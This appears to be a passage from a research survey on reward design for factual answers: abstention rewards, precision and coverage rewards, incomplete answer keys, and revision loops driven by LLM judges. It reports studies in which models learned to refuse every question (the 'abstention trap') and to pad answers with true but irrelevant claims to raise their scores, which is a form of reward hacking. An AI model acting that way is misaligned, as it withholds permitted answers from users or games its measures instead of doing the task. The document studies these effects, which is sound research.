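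Training can also make models refuse too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in models trained with a higher reward for abstaining than for a wrong answer. Early in training, a model's attempts at a hard question may all be either wrong or refusals. The refusals then score above average, so training encourages them before the model has found a right answer, and some models end up refusing every question. *TruthRL* (2025) compared three rewards for abstaining. A positive reward led to too many refusals, a negative one led to more false answers, and zero worked best.

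### Paying for more content

One remedy is to reward the number of correct claims as well. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) first found that fine-tuning a model on its own most precise answers cut the correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with several rewards. A judge compared the resulting answers with the original model's, and the table gives the averages over six benchmarks.

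| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a small bonus for correct claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and a larger bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the precision reward alone raised the number of correct claims, even though the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 per answer. This may be because the formula divides the number of correct claims by the total plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. At equal precision, an answer with more claims therefore scores higher. For example, one correct claim out of one scores 1/2, while nine out of nine score 9/10.

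The judge nevertheless preferred the original answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that some of the facts in the new ones were less relevant to the question. They found that, with the small bonus for correct claims, the model padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This answer would score well for both precision and detail while leaving out nearly everything about Wildes. Counting correct facts doesn't reveal that omission, and F1@K has the same problem.

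Adding a reward for relevance fixed much of this, since the judge then preferred the trained model's answers more often than not. But with a larger bonus for correct claims, the answers became padded again.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and got almost no improvement. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used only a tenth of the published training steps, so the method may still work with the full number. Their more informative finding is that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

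They describe this as reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. But 36% of this model's biographies had irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the models that wrote at length. The highest was 46%. The reward clearly allows padding, but these figures don't show that training on it caused any. The counts of irrelevant claims are also probably too high. When two of the researchers checked a sample, only 55% of the claims that the automatic filter had rejected as irrelevant were actually irrelevant.

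A checklist rewards particular content, so the model gains less from padding. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment, the coverage-only reward produced much more complete answers, but three quarters of them contained an unsupported sentence, and nothing in that reward discouraged the model from inventing things. Splitting the reward between support and coverage improved both models on both measures compared with before training. The DeepSeek model gave slightly more answers that were fully supported under the split reward than under the support-only reward.

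The improvement was smaller across all four tests, where Qwen's share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. The checklist also rewards length indirectly, since a longer answer has more chances to cover a point. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs a checklist of facts with a penalty for long or repetitive answers.

The choice of reward also affected other tasks. A judge preferred Qwen's creative writing to a fixed comparison text in 20.8% of cases before training, 10.8% after support-only training and 37.6% after coverage-only training. Penalizing only errors seems to have made the model's output more cautious in general, even on tasks with no facts to get wrong.

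### Answer keys with gaps

If a checklist leaves out a point, a model gets no reward for including that point and risks a penalty if the judge calls it unsupported.

An answer key with gaps has a more direct effect, because it marks a correct answer as wrong. Suppose the question asks for a word meaning "to make smaller", and the key lists "reduce" but not "diminish". The model answers eight times, four times with each word. The "reduce" answers score 1 and the "diminish" answers score 0, the same as a wrong answer would, so the average is 0.5. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, so the model learns to stop saying "diminish". If all eight answers had been "diminish", the model would have learned nothing, because they would all have scored the same.

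*Judging Is Not Enumerating* measured the harm done by such keys. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write answer keys for 2,400 vocabulary questions like this one in one pass, which tends to produce incomplete lists. The keys contained about half of the synonyms listed in WordNet, and 2,157 of them missed at least one. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B that differed only in the key used for the reward.

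Before training, 56.7% of the model's answers were in WordNet's list. Training with the full list raised this to 91.1%, and training with the model-written keys raised it to only 72.6%, which is 18.5 points lower. Training with the full list gave the higher score in all six pairs of runs.

The 18.5 points don't measure the effect of omissions alone, because the model-written keys also contained wrong words. At the end of training, 17.9% of the answers rewarded under those keys were wrong, compared with 4.1% under the full list. Only about 12% of the correct answers went unrewarded, mostly because the model favoured common words, which the keys usually had. Chen and colleagues think that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than the omissions. The test was also based on WordNet, which gave an advantage to the model trained on WordNet's list. WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, so some of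 the answers marked wrong were probably right.

They had also predicted that training would suppress the correct answers missing from the keys and narrow the model's range of answers. Neither happened in their fairly short training runs.

Their second experiment avoids the problems with WordNet. The model had to name a whole number that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5, so the researchers could compute every correct answer. The model-written keys contained 92.6% of the correct numbers and almost no wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 95.3% with these keys and to 97.2% with complete ones. The 1.9-point difference is small, but complete keys did better in all six pairs of runs.

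Together, the two experiments suggest that a nearly complete key does little harm while a poor one does a lot, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

Stronger models have the same problem. On the vocabulary task, models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters were all trained on keys written by the 14-billion model, and their losses were 23.3, 32.0 and 26.6 points, respectively. The largest model gave an answer on WordNet's list 74.0% of the time before training on these keys and 70.1% afterward.

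The developers of such a system might not notice if the model gets worse, because the only measure available during training is agreement with the key, which can rise at the same time.

### Revising on a judge's complaints

A judge can also do harm even when no model is trained on its judgments. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, returned its complaints to the model that had written the output, and let that model revise. They scored the revision with a program or an answer key rather than a judge. They compared this with telling the model to revise without any complaints and with giving it a perfect list of what was wrong.

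| After one revision | Instruction following: requirements met | Question answering: correct answers | Arithmetic: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from an ungrounded judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from a grounded judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect list of defects | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, revising with the ungrounded judge's complaints gave much worse results than revising without them. This judge saw only the response, not the instruction or its list of requirements. The model that wrote the response still had the instruction, so when told only to revise, it could reread the instruction and correct its own mistakes. It fixed 98 unmet requirements and broke 56 that it had already met. When given the judge's complaints, it fixed 90 and broke 331.

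The other two tasks give weaker evidence. In question answering, the ungrounded judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting knowledge, as in many real systems. The model lost 3.7 points when given the judge's complaints, but it also lost 3.0 when told only to revise, so the complaints may have done no additional harm. In arithmetic, where the judge saw the solution without the problem, its complaints did less damage than the instruction to revise alone, which led the model to make 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model with nothing to check its answer against treats the instruction as a hint that the answer is wrong.

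Repeating the process with the ungrounded judge made the responses worse. On 300 of the instruction-following responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the grounded judge, the share rose in every round, though barely in the third. When the model acted only on the ungrounded judge's most serious complaint, the loss in a single round shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8.

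Kumar and colleagues also tested a less extreme case than a judge that sees only the response. They hid just the requirements, so the judge saw what the user wanted but no rules on format, length or keywords, as might happen when a company keeps those rules in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 points, to 13.9 points below the share met when the model was just told to revise. Two repeats gave almost the same loss.

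Complaints from a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also did harm when it couldn't see the source, lowering scores by 9.2 points on instruction following, 7.3 on question answering and 3.7 on arithmetic. With the source, its complaints raised scores by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Gemini's complaints with the source had raised question-answering scores only a little and slightly lowered arithmetic scores, so access to the source was enough to make Haiku useful but not Gemini.

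These loops mostly measure the effect of wrong complaints and give much less evidence about missed omissions. In the instruction-following tests, all versions fixed a similar number of requirements (90 to 128) and differed mainly in how many they broke. The model broke 331 requirements after the ungrounded judge's complaints. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of these as unmet, and the other 146 were side effects of edits to something else. Some of the requirements called for particular content, such as a keyword, but the results don't separate those from the rest.

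A judge that overlooks an omission leaves the output as incomplete as it was, which wouldn't show up as a loss in these experiments. But a wrong complaint could create a new omission. If an ungrounded judge objects that nothing in the note supports the penicillin allergy, the scribe can most easily satisfy it by deleting the allergy, and the judge will probably pass the shorter note.
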